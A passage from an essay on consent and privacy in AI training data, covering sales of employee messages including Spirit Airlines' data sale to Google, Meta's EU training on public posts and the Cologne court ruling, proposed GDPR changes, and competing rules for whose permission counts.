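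SimpleClosure removes personally identifiable information before a sale. Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that Slack messages remain data about "identifiable people". Anthropic's interview transcripts raise a similar problem, but a message archive also shows who replied to whom, so a buyer who identifies one person can use the replies to identify the rest of the team.

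Staff often don't know that their companies are selling their messages and emails, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026). RELX's *Feeding Your AI With Employee Data?* advises employers to be open with staff about such uses because secrecy damages morale and makes people leave. That reason makes sense for a company that is staying in business, but not for one that is closing and no longer needs to keep its staff.

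### Spirit Airlines

The largest known sale was public because it went through a bankruptcy court. Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, shut down in May 2026 and agreed to sell its data for $10 million to Google, which intends to use it for training. The data includes an estimated 100 million emails, so the price is at most about ten cents an email.

The flight attendants' union objected, and 121 members of Congress criticised the sale. In the terms reported by Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, Google then agreed to several limits:

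- It would not receive health data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identification documents.
- The remaining data would go through a de-identification process.
- An independent assessor, chosen in collaboration with the union, would review the result.
- Google would not try to re-identify anyone.

Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that the flight attendants' union and others then withdrew their objections. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. The unions won more than any individual employee could have, but former staff had no individual choice, and it is unclear how well the exclusions work for ordinary emails. A medical file is easy to remove, but a message asking a colleague to cover a shift during chemotherapy is also health data, and someone has to find it among 100 million others.

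The sale also covers booking, frequent flyer and transaction data (Broderick 2026, *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*). US bankruptcy law has protections for customers' personal details when a sale would conflict with the company's privacy policy. These protections do not cover employees, which helps explain why the unions had to bargain. Someone who wrote to a Spirit employee, such as a supplier or a spouse, may have been protected by neither the law nor a union.

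### What an employer can authorise

| Case | What staff were told | Whether staff could refuse | Notice to people who wrote to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | What the software recorded and why | Not at first; later by pausing it or asking for exclusion | None reported |
| Closed start-ups | Often nothing | No reported way | None reported |
| Spirit Airlines | The sale became public in the bankruptcy case | Only through their unions, which won limits | None reported |

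In the United States, an employer usually owns the copyright in messages that staff write for work, and it can generally monitor its own systems if it has told staff that it does. It therefore has far more to license than Marta does, but it still can't authorise the use of everything in an archive. A customer who sends a letter keeps the copyright in it, and a client's secrets remain confidential even after the firm that promised to keep them closes.

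European law is stricter. Consent is doubtful when an employer asks its staff for it, so the employer would normally need another legal ground. It must also consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Flight attendants who emailed each other about rosters would not have expected their emails to train a chatbot, so a sale like Spirit's would be much harder to justify.

A bill proposed in Washington State would ban the sale of workers' data for AI training, even after de-identification. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complains that state law lets employers treat staff messages like "scrap metal they can sell to AI labs" (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). The bill would protect workers without a union, who are the great majority. It would also protect many of the people who wrote to them, since their messages are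 in the inboxes that companies could no longer sell.

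## Meta in Europe: training on public posts without consent

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced much the same difficulty in Europe as an employer with old staff emails, since people had published many of their posts years before chatbots were widely known. Instead of asking for consent, Meta relied on the legal ground of legitimate interests, which Anthropic also uses for people who are not its users. A German court let Meta go ahead.

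### From the pause to the start

Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) about its plan in March 2024. The DPC is Meta's lead regulator for the EU because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. In June, Meta told users that training would start on the 26th. The privacy group noyb then complained to regulators in 11 countries, according to *AI hot mess*, a critique by the German law professor Pesch (2025). The DPC asked Meta to wait, and Meta postponed the training.

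In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, and the board adopted one that December. Meta revised its plan, added safeguards that the DPC recommended, and announced on 14 April 2025 that it would begin training on 27 May.

Meta planned to train on everything adult users had made public since opening their accounts, including posts, comments, photos, captions and Marketplace reviews, and on their chats with its AI assistant. It notified users in its apps and by email, giving them about six weeks to object before training began. They did not have to give reasons, but HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, warns that an objection affects only future training.

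Pesch says Meta hid its objection form so well in 2024 that media outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it. Pesch still thinks Meta has given its users more control than its rivals have. Users of X mostly learned from a viral post that the company behind the Grok chatbot was training on their posts by default.

### The three steps of the test

A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to pass three steps, which the EDPB's opinion applies to AI:

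1. **Interest.** The developer needs a lawful aim that it can describe clearly and that is more than speculation. Making money can qualify. Szikszai, in *How to train AI lawfully?*, lists the EDPB's own examples, which include a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud.
2. **Necessity.** The data must help to achieve the aim, and there must be no equally effective method that intrudes less on people's privacy. The EDPB suggests considering anonymised or artificial data.
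3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people affected must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends on what the training could do to them, what they could reasonably expect, and which safeguards the developer offers.

The EDPB judges what people could expect by looking at whether their data was public, how they were connected to the company, what privacy settings were available, and whether they gave the company the data directly.

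Suppose that in 2015 Jonas posted a public photo on Facebook of his friend Lea in a hospital bed, with a caption wishing her luck with her chemotherapy. Lea has no Facebook or Instagram account. Meta's interest in a chatbot that understands how Germans write to each other easily passes the first step. One photo is hardly necessary for that, but a large collection of such posts may be. The third step is difficult because Lea published nothing, and Jonas, who chose to publish the photo, could not have foreseen this use of it.

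### Why the Cologne court refused to stop Meta

The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice body of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, applied for an injunction on 12 May 2025. German law lets such bodies sue over breaches of data protection law that affect consumers. It asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to forbid the training, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The application covered only public posts, so the court did not rule on chats with the assistant.

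The court held a hearing on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. In interim proceedings, judges examine a case only briefly, and Meta had to show only that its account of the facts was more likely true than not. The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, covers all three steps.

Meta passed the first because it described a specific product and was about to start work on it. The product was an assistant adapted to regional customs that could plan a holiday or help write a text.

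The consumer body argued that the training was unnecessary because Meta could use anonymised or artificial data, or train only on chats with its assistant. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the judges accepted Meta's reply that these methods would produce a worse product. They also refused to make Meta justify every item, reasoning that no developer could do that for a very large dataset.

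Weighing the interests involved, the judges thought the training would do little additional harm, because anyone could already see the posts and find them through a search engine. They took seriously the risk that the model might memorise and repeat personal details, and accepted that Meta could hardly remove data from a trained model. But Meta removed some identifying details before training, and users could object or make their posts private.

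The judges found that users could expect Meta to train on what they published from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. Users could not have expected this for earlier posts, the judges held, because most people did not know what training an AI involved, and Meta could not rely on other companies' practice of collecting text from the web. Hamburg's commissioner told the court that people might expect a company to improve its existing services with their data, but that building a separate model for anyone to use was fundamentally different.

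The older posts did not change the outcome. Users could still object, and the judges gave Meta's interest extra weight because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. In a statement quoted by The Express Tribune, the court concluded that Meta could use the data "even without the consent of those affected".

The reasoning about newer posts is partly circular. If a company can create an expectation by announcing its plans, then the more openly it announces them, the less the test restrains it. An announcement is of some use because it lets people change what they publish, but Meta withdrew this one within weeks, and a user could reasonably have thought the plan had been abandoned.

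The consumer body also argued that putting Facebook and Instagram data into one dataset broke the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from different services without consent. The judges held that the ban covers only deliberate linking of data about the same person.

### People in other people's posts

The judges acknowledged that objections do little for someone in Lea's position. If Jonas neither objects nor hides the photo, she cannot keep it out of the training data. Having her own Facebook account would not help, because her objection would not cover posts about her on other people's accounts. Schools, companies and other institutions cannot object for their accounts, so the photos they publish can be used for training as long as they are public.

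The judges nevertheless allowed the use of third parties' data. They considered the intrusion fairly slight given Meta's safeguards and thought specific harm to any one person unlikely. They relied partly on the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, another German state, which thinks a detail that appears only once in a huge dataset will probably be lost among the rest.

That is probably true of Lea's photo. It is less reassuring for someone whose illness came up in dozens of public posts, since models memorise repeated material more easily. Pesch adds that a model may also generate false statements about people in its training data, even those mentioned only once.

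| Record | Whose objection keeps it out | What Lea can do |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas's public photo of her | Jonas's | Ask him to object, hide the photo or delete it |
| A photo of her on her old school's public page | Nobody's | Ask the school to hide or delete it |
| Her private message, which Jonas shares with Meta's assistant | Probably Jonas's | Ask him to object |

The third row reflects Meta's objection form as Pesch found it in September 2025. In the form, Meta promised not to train on private messages "unless you or someone in the chat" shares them with its AI, which in effect lets one participant consent for everyone. The form also let users object to training on their chats with the assistant, although the Hamburg commissioner had written in May that they could not.

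Meta's separate form for people without accounts asks for more details and supporting documents. The commissioner describes it as a way to object to the use of data from the wider web and from companies that license data to Meta. It is unclear whether the form would cover Jonas's photo, and Pesch says Meta has no process for objecting to data that someone else has posted.

Without asking everyone for consent, Meta could cover many of the people its current form misses. Facebook users often tag the people in their photos, so Meta could leave out public posts that tag someone who has objected. It could also let institutions object. Neither change would protect Lea, who has no account to tag.

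### Sensitive data

The hardest part of the case concerned health, religion, political opinions and other data to which Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection. The article bans companies from using such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban covers a whole mixed dataset with even one sensitive item if a company collects the data in one piece and cannot separate the items. The EDPB's opinion did not help, because it left out sensitive data, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes.

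The Cologne judges agreed that Meta's dataset would certainly contain sensitive data. They held that what users had published about themselves fell under the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". If Lea had posted about her own chemotherapy on a public account, Meta could have used the post.

They refused to apply that exception to Jonas's caption. They reasoned that someone who publishes their own medical history gives up a protection, and that people can give it up only for themselves. This is the ordinary rule of consent, and it seemed to require a ban.

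The judges avoided the ban by applying the reasoning of a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. A search engine inevitably indexes some sensitive pages, so it has to act only when the person concerned asks. The judges held that the ban likewise needed "activation" in Meta's case, so Lea would have to ask for her data to be removed from the post or the training set. Otherwise, they argued, nobody could train a general model on large amounts of data in Europe, and the legislators who passed the AI Act cannot have intended that.

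This gives Lea a right against Meta itself, but she can use it only if she knows about the photo and asks before the training. A search engine can remove a link at any time, but a developer can only leave the photo out of its next model. Partly for this reason, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), warned developers in December 2024 not to assume that rulings on search engines apply to generative AI.

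The argument from consequences is also doubtful, because it shows that a literal reading would be very inconvenient, which is usually a reason to change a law. The judges seem to have had doubts too. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that they indicated they might refer the question to the Court of Justice in a full case.

### The critics and the replies

Pesch's sharpest criticism is of how the court reached its decision. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges had suggested delaying the training by two or three months and had said that the plan clearly violated the Digital Markets Act. One of the two was involved on the consumer body's side, but the other was an independent observer, and their accounts agreed. The next day the judges ruled the other way. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, but Pesch thinks they gave far too much weight to a one-page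 statement that the DPC had published the night before the hearing, accepting the training if Meta took certain measures.

Pesch also criticises the judges for not considering what the model was for. The judgment never mentions Llama, the family of general models that Meta was training, although the risk of exposing someone's data depends on who can use a model and for what. Pesch would have limited Meta to training and testing models for research until the risks were better understood.

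The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the ruling convincing and stresses that Meta had worked with the DPC for a year, added a right to object and removed identifying details. That is a fair reply to the charge that Meta ignored regulators.

Defenders of legitimate interests often argue that developers can't realistically ask for consent. Szikszai makes this case for data collected from the web, where a developer can't identify most of the people involved and few would agree. The argument is weaker for Meta's own users, because Meta emailed them to announce the training and could have asked for consent in the same message. Far fewer people would have agreed, and their posts might have been a poor sample of how Europeans write. The argument holds for Lea, because Meta had no way to contact her.

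### Later rulings and regulators' decisions

During the hearing, the Hamburg commissioner had announced urgent proceedings against Meta. According to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), the aim was to keep Germans' data out of the training for at least three more months. After the ruling the commissioner dropped the plan, citing the need for a consistent European position. Meta began training on 27 May.

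A month later SOMI, a Dutch foundation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to stop the training. The court dismissed the application in August as not urgent, reasoning that SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April and had waited too long. Pesch objects that SOMI was challenging a breach already under way, while the Cologne case concerned a future one. The two rulings left critics very little time, since the Cologne court could examine the plan only briefly and the Schleswig-Holstein court ruled that a challenge brought a month after training started was too late.

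Neither ruling settles whether the training is lawful. According to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*, the consumer body could not appeal the interim decision and would have to bring a full case. The DPC ordered Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked, but it is unclear what the regulator concluded.

### The proposed change to European law

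The clause on AI and legitimate interests that EU governments now support began as Article 88c in a European Commission proposal of November 2025. A discussion paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, shows that the Commission also proposed the exception for sensitive data. That exception is in tension with the Cologne ruling, in which the judges reasoned that legislators saw no need for one.

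The proposal has had an uneven reception:

- In February 2026, the EDPB and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions saw no need for the clause on legitimate interests, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.
- In April, the governments opposed it too, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported.
- By September, a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, had restored it with German support.
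- On 21 October, the governments adopted it as Article 88bis in their negotiating position.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the result a "digital expropriation". The group objects that it would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data that people entered decades ago. The Council added references to the right to object and to a company's general duty to comply with the law, but noyb points out that both already apply.

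Helen McEntee, the Irish minister, defended the whole package as "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026)). A legal reply to noyb is that the clause, as Cornelißen summarises it, refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which contains the necessity and balancing steps. If courts read it that way, a developer would still have to pass all three steps, and Article 88bis would mainly settle whether training can count as a legitimate interest.

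noyb reads it as an automatic finding in the developer's favour. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, makes the more cautious claim that the clause risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. This seems the likelier danger. A judge who already gave Meta's interest extra weight because of the AI Act would probably give it more if the GDPR itself mentioned AI training.

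Training in Europe therefore still depends on the old test in December 2026. The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, where the camps were far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

### Which company has to answer an objection

Even the governments' text keeps the right to object, but Lea can use it only if she knows whom to write to. The most detailed guidance on this comes from the UK, whose law still closely resembles the GDPR. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* treats the company that actually makes the decisions as the controller, even if a contract names another. The ICO kept this position after its 2024 consultation.

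Meta decided to collect public posts and train on them, and the Cologne judges treated it as the controller. It therefore has to answer Lea's objection itself, even if telling her to ask Jonas is practical advice.

Responsibility is harder to trace when several companies are involved. For example, a travel agency might send its customers' letters to an AI developer, which adapts its general model to the agency's needs.

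| Use of the data | Who answers a customer's objection |
|---|---|
| The developer adapts the model on the agency's instructions | The agency |
| The agency has little real control over how the developer adapts it | Both, as joint controllers |
| The developer reuses the letters to train its next general model | The developer, which first needs the agency's agreement to share the letters |
| Another company downloads the general model and modifies it for its own purposes | That company for its own use; the developer for the original training and for publishing the model |

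The ICO thinks developers and the businesses that buy access to their closed models will often be jointly responsible, because those businesses can rarely see or change how the models work. Joint controllers must agree who does what, but a customer can object to either of them, which helps someone who knows only the name of the business they dealt with, such as a travel agency.

The ICO also says that using personal data incidentally still counts as using it. It says a developer that claims it cannot identify anyone in its data has to show this and let people send further details that would help to find them. For example, Lea could send a link to Jonas's photo.

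Meta has released Llama models for anyone to download, and as with published chat logs, nobody can recall the copies once a model is public. The ICO therefore expects developers to erase or anonymise personal data before they publish a model or, if they can't, to control who can access it.

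## Five rules for conflicting permissions and the arguments for them

In most of these cases, one person's answer decided what happened to everyone's data. For example, Jonas could keep the hospital photo of Lea out of Meta's training, but Lea could not. A rule that lets one person answer for others needs an argument, and the philosophy of consent helps show what that argument must establish.

### Consent as waiving a right

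Philosophers usually treat consent as a way of giving permission or waiving a right, which Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, calls the standard framework. *Consent in Clinical Research* adds that someone who consents communicates an intention that another person would not wrong *them* by treating them in a certain way.

So if an AI company owes a customer a duty not to use her letter, an employee's consent does not change that.

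Consent also covers only certain acts, and philosophers call those acts its scope. The customer let the firm read her letter so that it would send her supplies. Training a model is a different act, and her consent doesn't cover it.

An act can be justified without consent. A paramedic may search an unconscious stranger's phone for a relative's number, because the stranger's need outweighs their privacy. A developer that trains without someone's consent therefore has to show either that the training infringes no right of theirs or that something outweighs the right. The European balancing test for legitimate interests is a legal version of this weighing.

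### Which claimants have rights

A decision can affect someone badly even if they have no right to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a patient who refuses to wait in line for an organ. The decision may matter more to that patient than anything else in their life, but they have no right to an organ that belongs to someone further up the list.

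One way to tell a right from an interest is to ask whether an act would wrong the person even if it did no harm. Someone who secretly reads a stranger's diary wrongs the stranger, even if nothing comes of it. Someone who opens a better café next to an existing one may ruin its owner without wronging them.

In the example of the employee at a medical supplies firm, this test gives roughly the following results:

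| Claimant | Right that training could infringe | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Privacy in their own words | Better answers in future |
| Customer | The confidence in which she mentioned her diabetes | Not having strangers learn of it |
| Colleague | Probably some control over the email, though they sent it at work | Not being known for blaming others |
| Person who made the faulty change | Probably none, unless the email identifies them | Reputation |
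| Employer | Copyright in the code, and its confidentiality | Not looking incompetent |
| Annotator | The pay and conditions they agreed to | Knowing what the ranking will teach |
| AI company | None in the pasted text beyond what the employee could give it | A better model |

It is harder to decide whether other people with diabetes should have a say. If a model learns from many such letters which purchases or phrases suggest the illness, someone could use the model to guess who else has it. These people therefore have an interest in what the customer shares, but if that gave them a veto, any of them could stop her from telling anyone about her own health. A veto seems more plausible for identical twins, since one twin who publishes their genome publishes the other's too.

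### The contributor decides

Chatbot companies mostly let the contributor decide, through one setting on the user's account. The user is the only claimant they can easily reach, and often the only person who knows whether a pasted letter was private. In ordinary life, people are also free to repeat much of what others tell them. Someone who wants advice about a landlord has to describe the landlord, and it would be absurd to require the landlord's permission.

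This is a good argument for letting people discuss others with a chatbot, but a much weaker one for training on those conversations, because the advice does not depend on the training. The employee had to show the chatbot the customer's letter to get a reply drafted, but would have got the same reply if the AI company had deleted the letter afterwards.

Contributors can also expose people they never mention. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) illustrate this in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* with the American retailer Target. Target knew that a few of its customers were pregnant because they had signed up to its baby shower registry. Its analysts worked out which purchases set these women apart, then searched everyone else's records for the same pattern to find other customers who were probably pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority",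 because the few who disclose something make that choice for everyone else.

Basic statistics explain why refusing has so little effect. Suppose a shop wants to know what share of its pregnant customers buy a particular lotion. It can estimate the share to within about one percentage point with 10,000 volunteers, and to within a tenth of a point with a million. One more refusal makes no measurable difference to either estimate. The volunteers do have to resemble the other customers. Barocas and Nissenbaum likewise say that a refusal matters less as the people who agree come closer to a representative sample.

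In the same way, the customer's refusal would keep her name and her order out of the training data, but would hardly affect what a model learns about people with diabetes in general. Any rule based on individual permission has this problem, including rules that require more people to agree, so it doesn't count against the contributor rule in particular. It is a better argument for limiting how companies use inferences, for example by forbidding a shop to guess its customers' illnesses.

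The main objection to the contributor rule is that the employee can't waive the customer's right. Defenders could reply that a developer can limit what the contributor decides. When a user pastes a long text, the chatbot could ask whether it includes someone else's details and leave those passages out of training. This would catch honest mistakes, though many users would click past the question.

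As companies apply the rule now, they may train on the whole example record, including the customer's illness and the firm's code, if the employee left the training setting on. If the employee switched it off, they may not train on the record unless someone rates the answer, but the customer is then protected only by a choice that probably had nothing to do with her.

### Everyone identifiable must agree

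An all-party rule follows most directly from treating consent as a waiver. If four people have rights in a record, the developer needs four waivers. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. For written records, a developer would have to find everyone identifiable in the text, ask each of them, and drop the record if anyone refused.

The rule is expensive because the chances of refusal add up. If each person agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, a record with *n* people survives with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

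| Chance that each person agrees | 1 person | 2 people | 4 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |

The example record has about four people in it: the employee, the colleague, the customer and whoever made the faulty change. Even if each were 80% likely to consent, the developer would lose 59% of such records by requiring all four to agree.

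People's answers are unlikely to be fully independent. Colleagues who trust each other may all say yes, and if everyone in a record always gave the same answer, 80% of the records would survive however many people were in each. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the developer can reach everyone. If the developer could reach each of the three people other than the employee only half the time, and counted silence as refusal, it would get a yes from each of them only 40% of the time, and about 5% of the records would survive.

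The losses would also be uneven. At an 80% consent rate, a record about one person is more than seven times as likely to survive as one about ten. The remaining data would have plenty of recipes and spreadsheets but few family quarrels, group projects or complaints, so the model would probably get worse at helping people deal with other people.

A more serious objection is that asking for consent can itself do harm. To ask the customer, the AI company would have to work out who she is and tell her that someone at the firm pasted her letter. If a user had asked for advice about leaving a violent partner, the company would have to write to the partner. The rule also lets people block criticism of themselves, so a bad landlord could keep every tenant's complaint out of the data.

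Supporters can avoid this by assuming people refuse unless the developer can safely ask them, and by removing their details instead of dropping the whole record. This is a sensible default and keeps more data, but it depends on the developer removing enough detail, and research on Anthropic's interview transcripts suggests that people often remain identifiable without their names.

In the example, the customer would probably refuse if anyone asked her, and the record would stay out of the training data. If the company removed everything about her and the two colleagues, the employee's consent would be enough for what was left. That would include the twelve lines of code, because this rule gives no say to a firm, which is not an identifiable person.

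### The rights-holder or host decides

The employer gets a say if the decision belongs to whoever holds a legal right over the content, or to the service that hosts it. GitHub applies a version of this rule when a paying organisation's contract overrides its programmers' settings. Rights-holders often have lawyers and a public address, and one answer from them can cover thousands of records. They also hold a right they can waive, unlike a user who pastes in someone else's work.

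Rights-holders on the open web state their wishes in many different ways, and developers can easily miss them. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion links to images with captions. In a sample of about 4.8 million images with English captions, they searched the caption, any text in the picture, and the information stored in the image file. They found a copyright notice or claim on about 123,000 images, or 2.6%. Fewer than 750 of these images had one in more than one place, and a developer that checked only captions would have missed over 90% of them. From a larger sample, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million images in the full collection carry such a notice.

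Many owners also put a visible watermark on their pictures. Lee and colleagues checked 955 images by hand and estimated that 9% to 13% of the collection has one. Of four software detectors, even the most precise was right about only half the images it flagged.

A copyright notice does not mention AI, so it is weak evidence that the owner objects to training. A website's terms of service are often clearer. Lee and colleagues read the terms of the 50 web domains with the most images, which together supplied about 45% of the sample. About 60% of those images came from domains whose terms forbid automated copying.

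But the domain often belongs to neither the photographer nor the website where the picture appeared. Nearly half of these images came from content delivery networks and web hosting services, which store files for other companies. CommonPool records the address of the image file, not of the page that displayed it, so the dataset's users can't look up the terms the owner chose.

### How the draft standard combines signals

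A common signal would remove some of this confusion. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, has been drafting one. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three uses that a signal can allow or disallow: training a generative model, giving such a model material that the user did not supply directly, and search. A companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), describes how a website would send these signals, either in the headers that accompany a page or in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors what they may collect.

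If several parties send signals about the same item, a developer combines them separately for each use:

1. If any signal disallows the use, the result is "disallowed".
2. If none disallows it and at least one allows it, the result is "allowed".
3. If nobody has expressed a preference, the result is "unknown", and the draft does not specify what the developer should do.

If a photographer disallows training on a wedding picture but the website that shows it allows training, the result is "disallowed". The photographer can still license the picture to one developer, because a contract can override the signal.

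As with an all-party rule, one refusal is enough to block training under this rule, but silence does not block it. If the website allows training and the photographer has sent no signal, the result is "allowed". The bride probably has no way to send a signal about a picture on someone else's site, so she has no veto. Under an all-party rule, her silence would have kept the picture out.

The working group has not yet agreed on the draft's definitions. Keller and Thomson leave developers free to ignore the signals unless a law or contract requires otherwise. In the EU, a machine-readable signal may have legal force because copyright law lets rights-holders opt their works out of text and data mining.

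### When the host's default speaks for the owner

Keller and Thomson concede that a developer may be unable to tell whose preference a signal expresses. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, shows how often the preference is that of a company that rents space to the site owner. The study compared the signals of 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 with the templates that hosting and shop platforms use.

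Few sites opted out of AI training, with rates ranging from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 15% to 78% of these opt-outs, depending on the country. One shop platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, and without it the country's rate would fall to 0.8%.

Defaults mattered far more than the owners' own decisions. When a platform turned the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets on its users' behalf.

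On the waiver account, a platform's default counts as the owner's waiver or refusal only if the owner knew of it and let it stand. A Czech shopkeeper may not know that their online shop refuses AI training, and might even object, because they want chatbots to recommend their products. Site owners may also not hold the rights to everything they publish, and a rights-holder who does act can reach only their own copies. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that nobody can opt out everywhere a work appears online.

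Protective defaults are defensible because a developer who is wrongly refused loses only one website out of millions, whereas work used against its owner's will is hard to remove from a trained model. The same argument supports following the most restrictive signal when signals conflict. Lawenda notes that the loss is larger for small languages, because a few platforms can change how much Czech or Slovak text is available for training. Platforms could ask owners directly when they sign up. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, already asks about blocking AI crawlers when someone adds a new domain.

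In the example, the employer would almost certainly refuse if the AI company asked about the code, and the record would stay out. Under the draft standard alone, the record would be allowed if the employee's setting counted as "allow" and nobody else had sent a signal. The firm could prevent this only if it could mark its files and AI tools read the marks. This rule gives the customer no protection of her own, since her letter stays out if it happens to be next to the firm's code but can be used if the firm decides to license its complaints.

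### The group votes

Computer scientists have studied a smaller version of the problem, in which one person wants to post a photo of several friends who disagree about it. Their proposals include letting anyone veto the photo, taking a majority vote, and weighting each vote by how sensitive the photo is for that person.

These methods can give different results for the same record. Suppose the four people in the example vote on training, with sensitivity scored from 1 to 10:

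| Person | Vote | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes | 2 |
| Colleague | Yes | 2 |
| Person who made the faulty change | Yes | 3 |
| Customer | No | 9 |

The customer can keep the record out of the training data under a veto rule. The record goes in by three to one under a majority vote, but stays out by nine points to seven under a weighted vote.

Majority voting is hard to defend here. None of the three people at the firm can waive the customer's right alone, and voting together doesn't give them that power. Weighting fixes this case, but the outcome depends on who chooses the weights. If the developer scored the customer's illness at 6 instead of 9, the record would be included by seven to six. If people chose their own scores, anyone could claim a 10. A designer could deduct points from people when their vote changes the result, which discourages exaggeration, but the customer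 would then have to give up points to protect her medical information.

Voting works better when people can talk to each other. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of shared smart-home devices by Zhou and colleagues, in which participants reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios, in just over three minutes. Friends in a photo could probably do as well. But the customer and the firm's programmers have never met, and arranging a conversation about one chat record would cost far more than the record is worth.

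### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues therefore propose making the decision for whole categories of data. A regulator or company would ask a randomly chosen panel, called a "consent assembly", whether to allow a particular use. The idea comes from citizens' assemblies, such as those that discussed abortion and same-sex marriage in Ireland. Citizens' assemblies typically have 30 to 200 members.

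A consent assembly would work in four steps:

1. The organiser invites a large random sample of people and draws a panel from those who accept, balanced by characteristics such as age and gender, and perhaps by attitudes to privacy.
2. Members hear from the companies, independent experts and privacy groups, and question them.
3. They discuss the proposal in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator.
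4. They accept, reject or accept with conditions. The assembly makes a recommendation only if at least 75% of its members agree.

One argument for assemblies is that individuals rarely understand what they accept. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a "transparency paradox", in which a notice short enough to read leaves out important details and a complete one is too hard to follow. A panel that spends several days on one question can avoid this trade-off. An assembly can also include people whom the usual notice never reaches.

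Kyi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case, in which a start-up offers to pay several platforms for pictures that users uploaded years earlier. The panel includes users and people who have never uploaded pictures, since anyone may appear in someone else's photo. A separate panel of women and racialised people also meets, because AI systems have often harmed these groups. The assembly refuses because users could not have foreseen generative AI when they agreed to share their data. Since the researchers wrote the story, the refusal is not evidence of what a real panel would decide.

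Nobody has tried a consent assembly for training data yet, and with a 75% threshold, a panel could have a majority in favor and still make no recommendation. If 70% of the public would accept a use and members never changed their minds, a random panel of 100 would reach 75% only about one time in six. Deliberation tends to bring people's views closer together, but if a panel ended at 70%, the company's existing default would presumably stay in place.

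The larger difficulty is that group consent is not a waiver, since a hundred strangers can't give up the customer's right any more than her three correspondents at the firm can. An assembly's authority is closer to that of a legislature, which can set rules for people who disagree with them. It suits questions on which individual refusal achieves nothing, such as whether shops may predict pregnancy from purchases. Where individual rights are at stake, an assembly could set the default and leave each person free to depart from it. This would be compatible with the recommended defaults that Kyi and colleagues mostly discuss.

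An assembly would consider a general question, such as whether companies may train on work correspondence that employees paste into chatbots, and never the example record itself. It could well say yes on condition that companies remove customers' details first. The result for the customer would then depend on how well the company did that.

### The use must fit the setting

Under the remaining rule, the developer asks nobody for permission but may use a record only if the use fits the setting the information came from and the training does not expose anyone.

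The argument is that not every use of information needs a waiver. *Informed Consent* contrasts an examination of a patient's testicles, which clearly requires consent, with a doctor's careful look from across the desk at a mole on the patient's cheek, which may not. Both could detect cancer, but only the examination intrudes on something private. Similarly, a model that learns spelling from a published encyclopedia article seems to infringe nobody's privacy, though the publisher may still have a copyright claim.

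Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, first published in 2004, offers a test. It treats privacy as a matter of whether information flows in line with the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. As Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *IDP-Bench*, summarise it, the test looks at who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. The customer's complaint can be followed through two later uses:

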